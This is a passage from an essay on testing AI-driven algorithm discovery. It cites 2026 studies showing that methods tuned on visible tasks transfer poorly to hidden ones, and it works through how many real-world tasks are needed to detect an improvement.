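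Recent results show why the tests have to differ from the tasks used for development. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) compares two methods that had almost identical errors on familiar families of problems, 0.538 and 0.540. On new families, the method that had done very slightly better during development did worse, with an error of 0.632 compared with 0.601.

In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when AI agents wrote learning algorithms. Standard human algorithms led the best agent by 98 Elo points on datasets the agents could see and by 146 points on hidden datasets. The ranking of algorithms also changed from one dataset to another within the same task. The agents used open models from 2025, so their level is out of date, but stronger agents would face the same problem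 of choosing an algorithm for data they haven't seen.

More varied tasks seemed to help. Goldie and colleagues had one model revise another's instructions 30 times, using either a single task throughout or a new task each time. In fields that played no part in the revisions, the rating on hidden datasets rose from 983 with one task to 1,024 with 30. The margins of error overlap, so the gain is uncertain, but ratings also rose at each stage in between. Ratings on the visible datasets did not rise steadily and would have been a poor guide.

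These experiments support Forethought's procedure, since hidden and varied tasks did reveal which methods transferred. But every hidden task was digital. A method could pass them all by relying on conditions they share, such as instant results or a world that nobody else is changing, and only real-world tasks can reveal whether it fails without those conditions.

A larger improvement takes fewer real tasks to detect. Suppose a new learner is better than the old one at 80% of real tasks. In a trial of ten randomly chosen tasks, it would do better on most of them 97% of the time. If it is better at only 55% of tasks, a reliable comparison takes about 780. A company could therefore confirm a breakthrough in learning with a few partners and several months of data. But it would need its systems in use across much of the economy to guide a long series of small improvements by their effect on real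 work.
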